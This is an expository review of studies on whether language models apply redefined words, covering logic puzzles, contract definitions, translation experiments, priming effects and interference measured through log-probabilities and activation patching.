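In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in formal reasoning, where a definition has to hold through every step. They gave 30 problems in logic and circuit design to Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. All three models now have more capable successors.

One of the problems used Boolean algebra, in which every letter is either true or false. Ordinarily, AB means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". The prompt redefined AB as A + B and asked for a simpler form of AB + A′B. In ordinary notation, the answer is B. With the new definition, the expression becomes (A + B) + (A′ + B), which is always true because either A or A′ must be true. Claude applied the new definition, but ChatGPT and Gemini answered B.

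Another problem involved a NAND gate, a circuit component that normally outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. The prompt stated that it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. This time ChatGPT accepted the definition, while Claude evidently processed it but rejected it as an error and used the standard behaviour. This is a different failure from overlooking a definition, and it is arguably reasonable, since the sentence could be read as a false statement about NAND gates.

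On the problems with redefinitions, Claude and ChatGPT scored 85.7% and Gemini scored 71.4%, which correspond to six and five correct answers out of seven. Thota and colleagues write that all three models did worst on this type of problem, but by their own figures ChatGPT did slightly worse on ambiguous hardware questions. The study gives useful examples of how models go wrong, but seven problems are too few to estimate reliably how often they do.

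### When the model never sees the definition

In all of these tests, the prompt contains the definition. A contract or manual often defines a term once and then uses it for many pages, and a system that answers questions about long documents may show the model only a few passages. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval tests on contracts, the retrieved passages included the relevant definition only 29 to 44% of the time. When the definition is missing, the model may apply the ordinary meaning without any sign that it is wrong.

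Wu and Xiao made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The terms included common words with new meanings, invented words, and common words with their ordinary meanings. They then asked models multiple-choice questions with four options. The table shows the percentage of questions the models got wrong without the definitions.

| Type of term | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
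|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 36.5 | 44.2 |
| Invented word | 12.7 | 25.3 |
| Common word with its ordinary meaning | 4.2 | 14.8 |

Both models made more mistakes with redefined common words than with words they had never seen. A model has to rely on the surrounding text to interpret an invented word, and that text may give enough clues, but it has already learned a meaning for a common word, which is wrong under the new definition.

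Adding short definitions based on the source cut the overall error rate from 18.2% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra and from 28.5% to 2.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. These drops somewhat overstate how well the models applied the definitions, because the correct option often shared words with the definition. Choosing the option that shared the most words with the definition would have answered 69% of the questions correctly. On the rest, DeepSeek's error rate still fell from 30.8% to 9.1%.

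DeepSeek did little better when it wrote its own definition than when it had none. On a larger set of 761 questions, it answered 69.9% correctly without a definition and 96.6% with the source's definition. When it first explained the term from its own knowledge, it scored 70.8%, correcting 86 mistakes but making 79 new ones.

It was also hard to tell from the model's answers which ones were wrong. The researchers collected ten more answers to each of the 229 questions it had got wrong, and for 93 questions, all ten matched its first wrong answer. For common words with new meanings, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones.

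GPT-6 Astra almost always follows a definition it can see, but without one it often uses the ordinary meaning, a difference that a single accuracy score would hide. Some passages contain no clue that a word has a special meaning, and a human reader would make the same mistake there, so the mistake does not always show that the model failed to notice a missing definition. The multiple-choice format also gave the models no chance to ask for a definition or look one up, so the study provides only indirect evidence of whether they can recognise that one is missing.

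### Definitions that move a boundary

Most of the redefinitions above are word swaps or close to them, so a model can succeed by substituting one thing for another. Redefine makes "π" the name of another number, WinoDict gives one word the meaning of another, and Thota and colleagues give one logical operation the notation of another. A 100-second minute is still a unit of time, but its length is exact, so it has no borderline cases.

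A change in a word's criteria requires more of a model, and a good test has to include cases that the new criteria classify differently. Contracts are a good source of such changes because lawyers often narrow the meaning of everyday words.

Wu and Xiao drew their questions from a public collection of commercial contracts. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in an attachment, Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report any unauthorised use of the Trademarks. The question is whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. It seems that it must if the word has its ordinary sense, but under the contract's definition it need not. GPT-5.6 Terra answered correctly only when it was given the definition.

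The same thing happened with a contract that defined "Term" as the period from its signing date to its end date. Asked how long the required insurance had to stay in force, GPT-5.6 Terra answered correctly only when the prompt included the definition.

Across 1,500 contract questions, the definitions helped much less than these examples suggest. GPT-5.6 Terra, the only model to take this test, answered 78.7% correctly without the definitions and 84.0% with them. The definitions corrected 163 of its 320 mistakes but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. The researchers deliberately included many difficult questions, and they estimate that the model's error rate without definitions would be 13.2% over the full set of 6,529.

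One reason this model gained so little, despite following 95.0% of the Redefine items, is that a contract's definition may not be enough to settle the question. The definition may refer to another clause, or to an exhibit that the published contract leaves out. On a separate set of 671 questions built around the definitions themselves, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 98.2% when the prompt included the contract's own wording.

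Faulty questions are another reason not to read the 84.0% as a measure of how well GPT-5.6 Terra adopts new criteria. Language models wrote the questions and the answer key, and when two other models checked 20 of the contract questions against the source, both supported the intended answer on only 13. A model also sorted the 157 mistakes that remained after the definitions were in place. Its sorting is only suggestive, but it attributed 53 mistakes to the ordinary meaning prevailing over the definition and 39 to defects in the question.

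The individual items are better evidence that a current model can apply a narrower boundary when given one. The Trademarks question is still a limited test, because Exhibit A is a list and the model can check whether a name is on it without judging whether anything meets a condition. The correct answer is also that the name falls outside the definition, so a model that had merely become stricter about the word would get it right too.

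A stronger test would use a condition, such as being at least as wide as Mercury, and include questions about objects slightly above and below that width, such as Titan and Callisto.

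## How wording and nearby sentences change a redefinition's effect

The wording of a definition in a prompt may present it as a rule, a guess or part of a game, and later sentences may use the redefined word in its old sense. Two studies from late 2026 show that these differences matter a great deal, whereas they would matter little if a model applied definitions as fixed rules. One study varied the wording around a definition and the sentence the definition applied to, and the other added a sentence after the definition.

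### Translating nouns with new meanings

In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) had nine models translate Mandarin sentences into English after redefining one noun in each sentence. For example, a prompt might state that 码农 (mǎnóng), "programmer", means "apple". The model then translated a sentence that fitted either the ordinary meaning or the new one. If 码农 is translated as "programmer", a sentence that fits the ordinary meaning reads "I became a programmer many years after graduating", and one that fits the new meaning reads "These programmers are ripe enough to eat".

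The researchers used 150 nouns for animals, fruits, vehicles, occupations and musical instruments. They wrote 600 definitions, each giving a noun a meaning from a different category. They combined each definition with two sentences and five ways of introducing it, so every model received 6,000 prompts. A translation counted as using the new meaning only if it contained an accepted English word for that meaning and none for the old one.

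The models used the new meaning in 75.07% of their translations and the ordinary one in 19.01%. They used the new meaning in 85.86% of translations when the sentence fitted it and 64.29% when the sentence fitted the ordinary meaning. So the models usually followed the definition even when this turned a sensible sentence into nonsense, for example by saying that someone became an apple after graduating. Each category had only one sentence, so the size of this gap may depend on the five sentences the researchers chose.

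An odd sentence can also affect a translation when the prompt contains no definition. Without one, the models gave the ordinary translation 85.56% of the time in sentences that suited the noun, but 71.00% of the time in sentences that didn't. To allow for this, the researchers looked separately at cases where the same model had given the ordinary translation without a definition. Adding the definition in those cases still produced the new meaning 71.85% of the time.

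A second experiment used pairs of meanings from the same category, so that both fitted the sentence. For example, a prompt could say that the word for "apple" means "red grape" and then ask about fruit that is ripe enough to eat. The models used the new meaning 79.58% of the time. This is between the two rates from the first experiment, which makes sense if the sentence favoured neither meaning. It also means that models often adopt a new definition even when the original meaning would fit the sentence.

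Common words were harder to redefine than rare ones. In the first experiment, the models used the new meaning for 70.92% of the most common nouns, 75.33% of the middle group and 78.97% of the rarest. This is probably because models have a stronger semantic prior for words they have seen more often. The frequency of the word for the new meaning had no reliable effect.

The differences between models were much larger. DeepSeek-LLM-7B used the new meaning 24.65% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 97.97%. In each of the four model families with two sizes, the larger model used the new meaning more often, unlike the older models whose scores on the Redefine task fell with size.

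### How the prompt introduces the definition

The table shows how often the models used the new meaning with each of the five introductions.

| Introduction | Meanings from different categories | Meanings from the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore any new rule | 59.70% | 63.39% |
| A language game | 71.72% | 77.26% |
| A newly documented variety of Mandarin | 77.52% | 81.96% |
| A bare dictionary entry | 81.96% | 87.43% |
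| Use this even if it conflicts with standard Mandarin | 84.46% | 87.87% |

The bare entry worked better than the game or the new variety, perhaps because it doesn't limit where the definition applies. With the wording "in this game", it is unclear whether the translation is part of the game. A model that answers with the ordinary meaning may have interpreted the definition correctly but treated the request as outside its scope.

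Replacing "means" with "may mean" lowered the overall rate at which models used the new meaning from 75.07% to 57.34%, and every model's rate fell. The drop was 24.88 percentage points in sentences that fitted the ordinary meaning and 10.58 in those that fitted the new one. A careful reader would treat a tentative definition in roughly the same way, using the sentence to choose between the meanings. But even with "may mean", the models used the new meaning in 39.41% of sentences that fitted the ordinary one.

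Tentative wording also makes models less likely to accept false claims. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, presented models with falsehoods in 19 styles and then asked about the facts. The models were less likely to accept that London is the capital of France when told that it "might be", or that someone's brother believes it is, than when told in most other styles. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive.

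Repeating a definition didn't reliably strengthen its effect. When Wu and colleagues put five copies in a row, the rate fell slightly, to 71.65%. Two copies in a row gave 75.48%, but moving one before the task instruction and the other after the Mandarin sentence gave 86.56%. The separated copies were also on their own lines, so the layout may explain some of the difference.

The effect of reasoning depended on the model. When the prompt said to ignore the new meaning, GPT-5.5 used it in 29.08% of its translations without reasoning and in none with reasoning. With the other four introductions, GPT-5.5 with reasoning used the new meaning almost 100% of the time. Reasoning led two Qwen3 models to use the new meaning almost every time, even when the prompt told them not to. The smaller model's overall rate rose from 56.68% to 98.63%, and the larger one's rose from 88.43% to 99.55%.

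### Adding a sentence after the definition

Goworek and Dubossarsky studied what happens when a sentence comes between a redefinition and the point where the model has to use it. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The example below uses "letter" and "mouse", but the results are averages over all 870 word pairs.

Redefining "letter" as "mouse" immediately before the sentence about the cat raised the probability of "letter" in that sentence to 59% and cut the probability of the ordinary word, "mouse", from 18% to 2%.

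The researchers then added a sentence before the one the model had to complete. It was either an ordinary sentence, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", or the same sentence with "letter" in place of "mouse", "The letter eats crumbs". They never told the model that this sentence was related to the redefinition. The two directions of redefinition and two kinds of sentence gave four combinations.

| Redefinition | Added sentence | Relation | Main result |
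|---|---|---|---|
| "letter" means mouse | The letter eats crumbs | reinforcing | little change |
| "mouse" means letter | The letter eats crumbs | contradicting | preference flips from "mouse" to "letter" |
| "letter" means mouse | The mouse eats crumbs | competing | preference flips from "letter" to "mouse" |
| "mouse" means letter | The mouse eats crumbs | compatible | "mouse" becomes less likely but there is no flip |

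In the reinforcing case, the sentence uses "letter" with its redefined meaning. In the contradicting case, the redefinition makes "mouse" mean "letter", but the sentence seems to use "letter" to mean "mouse". The competing sentence still uses the ordinary word for the animal. The compatible sentence shows that "mouse" has kept its old meaning, but doesn't show what to call a letter.

Without a redefinition, adding the sentence "The letter eats crumbs" had little effect. It did not lead the model to call the animal a letter in the next sentence, and it raised the probability of "mouse" by about 5 percentage points. One odd use of a word was not enough to redefine it, but could reverse the effect of an explicit redefinition.

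The researchers repeated the experiment with four other wordings, using 56 pairs of nouns. Both flips appeared again, but the weakening in the compatible case was less consistent. With two of the wordings, the probability of the substituted word rose by 5 points and 1 point instead of falling.

The 870 pairs are also weaker evidence than 870 independent pairs would be, because they reuse the same 30 words and their sentences. Some pairs mix parts of speech, such as a noun and a verb, so a substitution can break the grammar as well as change the meaning. The study used only one model, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

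### Where a stipulated meaning begins and ends

A definition can apply to text that comes before it. When Wu and colleagues put their definition after the Mandarin sentence, the models used the new meaning 75.18% of the time, almost as often as when the definition came first. Attention only covers earlier text, so the vectors at the noun could not have contained the new meaning. The models must have combined the sentence and the definition after reading both. A model can therefore follow a redefinition without changing how it first represented the word.

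A prompt can also limit how long a definition lasts. In one of Goworek and Dubossarsky's alternative wordings, the definition applied "for the rest of this conversation", and in another it applied "for the next sentence only". In the reinforcing case, the next-sentence definition covers "The letter eats crumbs" but should have expired by the sentence about the cat. The added sentence raised the average probability of "letter" by 15 points when the definition applied to the whole conversation and lowered it by 14 when it applied only to the next sentence.

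The model was therefore sensitive to the stated limit, but it probably didn't treat the definition as expired. If the probability of "letter" started near the 59% from the main experiment, a 14-point fall would still leave it at about 45%.

The competing sentence sharply reduced the use of the substituted word, but it may not have cancelled the redefinition, because it doesn't contradict it. If "letter" now means mouse, "mouse" can still mean mouse too, so the model may only have chosen the more common of two synonyms. To find out whether the redefinition still held, one would have to ask the model what "letter" refers to in a new sentence.

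This problem arises because the prompt tells the model how to interpret a word, while the test measures which word it produces. To address this, one alternative wording told the model to change only its interpretation of the words, not its own use of them. With that wording, the added sentence in the contradicting case reduced the average probability of the substituted word by 33 points, so that probability must have been at least 33% before the sentence was added. The model had therefore applied the definition to its own writing despite the instruction.

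Using a new meaning when told not to is as much a failure as not using it when told to. The table shows how often four of Wu and colleagues' models used the new meaning under these two explicit instructions. A model that followed both perfectly would score 0% in the first two columns and 100% in the last two.

| Model | Told to ignore it, sentence fits old meaning | Told to ignore it, sentence fits new meaning | Told to use it, sentence fits old meaning | Told to use it, sentence fits new meaning |
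|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% | 55.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.0% | 73.7% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 93.5% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 4.3% | 38.7% | 7.7% | 50.3% |

Gemma-3-27B used the new meaning most often of the nine models, but it did so almost regardless of the instruction. DeepSeek-LLM-7B ignored most of the definitions it was supposed to use, as well as most of those it was supposed to ignore. GPT-5.5 was the only model that used the new meaning most of the time when told to and less than half the time when told not to. The rates for GPT-5.5 and seven of the other models would look quite different in a test that only rewarded using the new meaning.

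The instruction to ignore the definition was slightly unclear, because it told the model to "ignore any newly created lexical rule" and then stated the definition without saying that this was the rule to ignore. GPT-5.5 mostly went wrong when the ordinary meaning made the sentence absurd, as in "I became a car many years after graduating", where a reader might well look for another meaning. But with reasoning switched on, it followed the instruction every time, so the intended meaning was not too hard to find.

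Over-adoption matters in practice because translation systems often add dictionary entries to a prompt automatically, and some will be wrong for the text. Wu and colleagues recommend leaving out an entry known to be unsuitable instead of including it and telling the model to ignore it.

An unwanted word may influence an answer without appearing in it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave five models a secret word and told them to keep it out of their stories. None of the stories contained the word, but a second model could often tell from the setting and imagery which of two stories went with it, with up to 79% accuracy. So although GPT-5.5's score of zero shows that it kept the new meaning's words out of its translations, the definition may still have affected them.

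### Inferring what the writer means, or repeating recent words

These results may occur because the model infers what the writer wants. "May mean" suggests doubt, a game suggests that the redefinition has a limited scope, and a sentence about ripe programmers suggests that the new meaning is in use. A later sentence that contradicts the definition could suggest that the writer has changed or abandoned it.

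Another explanation is priming, in which words that appeared recently in the text become more likely in a model's output, whatever their role. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found this in all five models they tested and called it contextual entrainment. Even a single random word placed before a question became more likely to be given as the answer. Its probability often rose by a factor of 10 to 100, but usually from between 0.001% and 0.1%. A hundredfold rise from 0.1% reaches only 10%, far below the rates in the redefinition studies.

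Several of Wu and colleagues' comparisons suggest that priming is not the whole explanation. "Means" and "may mean" put the same English noun in the prompt, but "may mean" led to much less use of it. Priming alone would also not predict that five copies of a definition work less well than one. The clearest case is GPT-5.5 with the language game. In sentences that fitted the ordinary meaning, its use of the new meaning fell from 93.7% with one copy to 30.8% with five.

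Comparisons between models of different sizes also give evidence against priming. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much more likely a sentence becomes when it has already appeared in the prompt. Across 26 models, the increase was smaller in larger models. If priming explained the use of new meanings, larger models should use them less, but Wu and colleagues found that they use them more.

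Du and colleagues found that larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models were less likely to accept false claims, while Wu and colleagues found that larger models from the same two families were more likely to accept new definitions. This would make sense if larger models are better at distinguishing false claims from new definitions, since a writer can be wrong about the capital of France but can decide what a word means for the length of a task. The studies used different tasks and mostly different model sizes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

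Priming is a more serious rival explanation for Goworek and Dubossarsky's results. In both flips, the model came to favour whichever of the two words was in the added sentence. In the other two cases, the added sentence contained the word the model already favoured, and there was no flip. A simple preference for the most recent word would therefore predict the main pattern in all four cases.

A prompt containing a redefinition can change predictions even in sentences to which the redefinition doesn't apply. One prompt redefined "letter" as "mouse", using the wording "for the rest of this conversation", and then added "The mouse eats crumbs". This made "mouse" 34 points more likely in the sentence about the cat, but also 30 points more likely in "She put a stamp on the envelope and mailed the". Neither the old nor the new meaning of "mouse" fits the envelope sentence, so an inference about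 meaning can't easily explain the rise there.

Priming alone can't explain this result either, because the added sentence had very little effect without a redefinition. The redefinition may make both words plausible, and the model may then pick the more recent one. To control for priming by the redefinition itself, the researchers compared each prompt with one that had the same redefinition but no added sentence. That comparison doesn't control for priming by the added sentence.

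Both processes may occur in the same model. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, gave models an instruction followed by earlier answers that broke it. In one case, the instruction was to translate into Russian, but 43 earlier answers were in French. Hermes-4 70B reasoned that the user had probably meant French, and answered in French. In another case, the instruction was to answer "USA" every time, but eight earlier answers were "EU". The same model reasoned that it should correct the mistake and answer "USA", then answered "EU". The French answer followed from the model's stated view of what the user wanted, while the "EU" answer looks more like copying.

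To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues could have mentioned the new word without defining anything, for instance by putting "apple" in an unrelated sentence before asking for the translation about the programmer. If "apple" then appeared in many translations, priming would explain much of their result.

A more direct test would disrupt priming inside the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, Niu and colleagues identified 36 of the 1,024 attention heads as responsible for most of the effect on questions about capital cities. Switching off these heads lowered the distracting word's average rank among possible next tokens from about 38 to about 1,290, with little change to other abilities. The heads differed between types of question, so researchers would have to find the ones that matter for redefinitions. If a model still used the new meaning with those heads switched off, priming could not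 be the main cause.

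## How the ordinary meaning interferes with the stipulated one

The ordinary meaning of a redefined word can pull a model towards a wrong answer even when the model answers correctly. The strongest models now rarely give that wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra, for example, followed almost every redefinition when Wu and Xiao tested it on Redefine. To detect the pull when a model answers correctly, a researcher has to measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer.

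### A Stroop task for redefined words

In the Stroop task, a psychology experiment, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. They are slower and make more mistakes when the word names a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. Interference is the difference in performance with and without this conflict, so someone who names every colour correctly can still show it by answering more slowly.

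An experiment published in June 2026 made the same kind of comparison for redefined words. Each item involves four words:

- The *familiar word* is the one that the prompt redefines, such as "doctor".
- The *target* is its stipulated meaning, such as "forest".
- The *distractor* is a word that goes with the ordinary meaning, such as "hospital".
- The *neutral control* is a word with only weak associations, such as "class".

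The conflict prompt says that in this game "doctor" means "forest", then asks for a word related to "doctor". The control prompt is identical except that "class" replaces "doctor" in both the definition and the question. For each prompt, the score *S* is the model's preference for the target over the distractor:

*S* = log P(target) − log P(distractor)

interference = mean *S* with neutral controls − *S* with the familiar word

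The mean covers six control words for each item. If interference is positive, the familiar word has made the stipulated answer harder to reach.

In one case, "doctor" scored 8.03 and "class" scored 16.78, a difference of 8.75 nats. Each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so 8.75 nats is a factor of about 6,300. The model's odds for "forest" over "hospital" were about 19 million to 1 with "class" and about 3,100 to 1 with "doctor". An accuracy test would count both answers as correct, so it would not show the difference.

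The design also partly controls for priming. The word "forest" appears once in each prompt, so any boost from its having just appeared should largely cancel out in the subtraction. But because the word is in the prompt, a model can succeed by repeating what follows "means". The experiment therefore tests whether a model can look up a definition, not whether it can reason with the new meaning, as WinoDict requires.

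### How large the interference is

The experiment tested six open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned versions of five of them, on 176 items with four wordings each. Average interference was positive in all 11 models, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71 nats, so the familiar word reduced the odds by a factor of about 4 to 15. Depending on the model, 61% to 95% of prompts showed interference.

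The size of the effect depended on the kind of redefinition.

| Kind of redefinition | Example | Distractor | Items | Mean interference (nats) | Cases with interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "small" means big | tiny | 80 | 1.16 | 70% |
| Unrelated meaning | "doctor" means forest | hospital | 36 | 3.97 | 92% |
| One of several existing senses | "jaguar" means car | animal | 30 | 2.66 | 86% |
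| Technical sense | "thread" means process | sewing | 30 | 2.54 | 84% |

Opposites probably show the least interference because "big" is closely associated with "small", so the familiar word helps the target as well as the distractor. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, interference for opposites was negative, at −0.63 nats, which means the familiar word helped.

People show a similar difference when they learn second meanings for foreign words. *The Effect of Semantic Similarity on Learning Ambiguous Words* found that a word's first meaning makes an unrelated second meaning harder to learn and a related one easier. The models also had the most trouble with unrelated meanings, though related ones still caused interference on average.

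Presenting the definition as a rule in a game produced more interference (3.15 nats) than presenting it in a glossary (2.06), as a definition "for this passage only" (1.94) or in a technical document (1.75). The game prompt also had a different layout, with a separate question and a line for the answer, so the idea of a game may not have caused the increase. Not all models followed this pattern. For the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, interference fell from 5.00 nats in the game to 0.82 in the technical document, but the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B showed less interference in the game than in the glossary.

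Two of the model families came in two sizes, and in these the effect of size depended on instruction tuning.

| Model family | Smaller model (nats) | Larger model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, base (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) | 2.31 | 2.71 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 2.58 | 1.72 |
| Gemma-2, base (2 and 9 billion parameters) | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2, instruction-tuned | 2.56 | 1.31 |

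Instruction tuning was associated with more interference in the smaller models and less in the larger ones. Two model families are too few to establish a trend, but the results don't support the idea that interference always grows with model size.

The experiment also measured each model's preference between "hospital" and "forest" when the prompt contained "doctor" but no redefinition. A stronger initial preference for the distractor predicted more interference, even after adjusting for word frequency and length. This fits the finding from the translation experiments that common nouns are harder to redefine. The slope of this relationship was 0.20 for unrelated meanings, 0.19 for technical senses and 0.15 for existing senses. For opposites, the kind of redefinition with the most items, it was 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

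### Repairing the answer with activation patching

The second part of the experiment used activation patching to find which positions in the prompt the interference depends on. It tested only opposites, using the game wording, in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

Take a prompt that says "small" means "big" and then asks for a synonym of "small". The experiment patched three positions: "small" in the definition, "big" in the definition, and "small" in the question. It ran the model on a control prompt, with a word such as "thing" in place of "small", and copied the vectors at those positions into the run on the conflict prompt. The measure of success was recovery:

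*R* = (*M*<sub>patched</sub> − *M*<sub>conflict</sub>) / (*M*<sub>control</sub> − *M*<sub>conflict</sub>)

Here *M* is the target's logit minus the distractor's. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and for single-token words *M* equals *S*. If *M* is 6 in the control run and 4 in the conflict run, a patch that raises it to 5 has a recovery of 0.5. A patch with a recovery of 1 removes the interference completely, and a patch with a negative recovery makes the answer worse.

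Patching all three positions gave an average recovery between 0.92 and 1.06 in each of the five models. Patching only the two occurrences of "small" at the same layer gave between 0.59 and 0.89. Also patching "big" increased recovery, even though the word is the same in both prompts. Its vector can differ between the runs only because attention has brought in information from earlier in the prompt, where one run had "small" and the other had "thing". The vector at "big" therefore reflects something about the word that "big" defines.

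The near-complete recovery is less informative in three of the models, where the best place to patch was the input to layer 2 or 3. Vectors that early still mostly reflect the words themselves, so copying them is almost the same as editing the prompt to say "thing" instead of "small". In the other two models, Gemma-2-2B and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, the patch worked about halfway through the model, with recoveries of 1.05 and 0.92, so the information that mattered was evidently still concentrated at those three positions.

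A further test kept the control vectors for both occurrences of "small" but took the vector for "big" from a different item, such as one that defines a word as "cold". Recovery was lower for all 142 model-item combinations, and average recovery was negative in every model.

| Patch | Change in target logit | Change in distractor logit | Change in *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three vectors from the matching control | +0.2 | −3.7 | +3.9 |
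| Vector for the target word from another item | −8.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 |

The mismatched patch lowered the distractor more than the matching patch did, but it lowered the target even more. Suppressing the old associate is therefore not enough to produce the stipulated answer, which also needs support from the definition.

This test doesn't show exactly what the vector at "big" contains. The replacement vector usually came from a definition with a different target, so the patch removed much of the model's information about "big" as well as any link between "big" and the redefined word. "Big" was therefore likely to lose support. A fairer replacement would come from a definition that gives the meaning "big" to another word. If recovery still failed, the vector would have to contain information about the specific pairing of "big" with the redefined word.

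Some later components of the models carry information from these positions to the answer. Switching off one attention head in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-1.5B during the patch cut recovery from 0.99 to 0.37. Switching off the same head in the instruction-tuned version cut recovery from 0.92 to 0.63. Other components worked against the patch. The five models had eight components in total that each raised recovery by more than 0.3 when switched off. Gao and Gao found a similar opposition with flipped labels, and other researchers have found attention heads that compete when a prompt states a false fact.

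Each of these prompts contained only one definition, so the model could not confuse it with another. A glossary may contain dozens, from which the model has to retrieve the right one. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes several ways a model can retrieve items paired in a prompt, such as using the pair's position in the list or looking for the pair that contains the word in question. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) found that models locate stated facts by their order of mention, and that the internal addresses of later facts are closer together than those of earlier facts. In a long glossary, a model might therefore apply a neighbouring definition by mistake, even if the words' ordinary meanings had no influence.

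### An old concept or an old association?

Interference might mean that the model still applies its original concept of a doctor whenever the word appears. But even when the prompt redefines "doctor", the word might make "hospital" more likely simply because the two often occur together in the training text.

Language models do show associations of this second kind. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) found that models told that a man likes yellow went on to say that he drives a school bus, and called the effect semantic leakage. The models could have been making a poor inference about the man. To test this, Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, gave nine models prompts that described one person and then asked about another. They told the models that Henry likes koalas, for example, and then asked for Michael's favourite food. The answers still tended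 to be closer in meaning to "koalas" than answers to a prompt that didn't mention koalas. In four of the models, the tendency was stronger with two people than with one.

Chen and colleagues found the same with gender stereotypes. In four base models, they measured how much a sentence shifted the odds of "she" versus "he" as the next word. Sentences in which a person only came across something stereotyped, such as by walking past a cosmetics store, shifted the odds 81% as much as sentences in which the person engaged with it, such as by shopping there. A word can evidently influence an answer without describing what the answer is about.

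This matters for the Stroop experiment because "doctor" appears twice in the conflict prompt and never in the control prompt. The word alone could make "hospital" more likely, even in a model that had fully adopted the new definition. One could measure this part of the effect by adding an unrelated sentence about a doctor to the control prompt. Any remaining interference would need another explanation.

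The "jaguar" items also favour the association account. Defining "jaguar" as "car" selects a meaning the word already has, without changing the criteria for being a car or an animal. Yet these items produced slightly more interference than the technical definitions, so interference of this size doesn't require a conflict between old and new criteria for a single concept.

The old criteria could also persist. Suppose a prompt redefines "planet" by size alone and then describes two unnamed bodies, both 5,200 km across, one orbiting the Sun alone and the other orbiting Jupiter. Both are planets under the new definition. If the model preferred "yes" less strongly for the second body, the old exclusion of moons might still be affecting its answer. The word "planet" would appear in both questions, so its presence could not explain the difference, but an association between orbiting Jupiter and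 the word "moon" might.

### Larger models and models that reason

The evidence on larger models comes from related tasks. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models a text version of the original Stroop task. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when the word and the colour matched to 55.5% when they conflicted. People's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. On conflicting trials, the models answered with the word 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. The gap was smaller in models with at least 27 billion parameters. But this task differs from redefinition because the model has to ignore a word rather than use it in a new way.

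*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three proprietary models on a sorting task that either matched gender stereotypes or went against them. For gender and career words, going against the stereotype lowered the probability of a correct response by 8.6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 showed little sign of interference, but the test measured whether responses were correct, so GPT-5 could still have had a weaker preference for the right answer when it conflicted with the stereotype.

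This kind of measurement can also miss interference in models that reason before they answer, because it compares only final answers. Once a model has written that "doctor" means "forest" here, it may give "forest" a probability close to 100% in its final answer, even if the ordinary meaning affected its reasoning, for example by making it more likely to mention hospitals.

The closest measurement on larger models comes from *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The study used *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by moving words around. For example, the rule "Wall is You" lets the player control the walls. The researchers wrote the rules either in plain language or as computer code. In 45 situations where the rules conflicted with ordinary expectations, they took the probability of the move that followed from the rules and subtracted the probability of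 the move that those expectations suggested.

| Model family | Smallest, plain language | Largest, plain language | Smallest, code | Largest, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (160 million and 12 billion parameters) | 0.155 | −0.112 | 0.018 | 0.180 |
| Qwen (0.6 and 32 billion parameters) | 0.484 | 0.089 | 0.098 | 0.252 |
| Llama-3 (1 and 70 billion parameters) | −0.098 | −0.183 | 0.091 | 0.290 |

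With plain language, the largest model in each family did worse than the smallest, and Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models have more trouble suppressing what they have learned. The experiment had no neutral control, such as a rule about an object with a meaningless name, so the scores combine interference with the general difficulty of finding the right move. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters got the best score in the table, reading plain language. It seems unlikely that this model understood the game better than Llama-3-70B, so it may have benefited from a shortcut, as the smallest PaLM may have on Redefine.

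The contrast between plain language and code is harder to dismiss, because the word "wall" appears in both versions of the "Wall is You" rule. Its presence alone can't explain why Llama-3-70B's average score rose by 0.47 when the rules were in code. One possibility is that code weakens a word's ordinary associations, since names in a program are often arbitrary labels. Another is that the associations stay just as strong, but the model gives more weight to a rule written in code. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because each score is only the difference between the two moves' probabilities.

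## Counterfactual premises: answering from what the model has learned is false

A counterfactual premise is a false statement that a model is asked to suppose is true, such as "Google developed the iPhone." This is different from giving "iPhone" a new meaning. If a prompt makes "iPhone" a name for Google's Pixel phone, the same sentence becomes true, but the history of Google and Apple stays the same.

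As with "planet", we can distinguish the redefinition from the supposition by asking a question that avoids the word. If we ask which company developed the phone Steve Jobs introduced in 2007, the answer is still Apple under the redefinition, but Google under the supposition.

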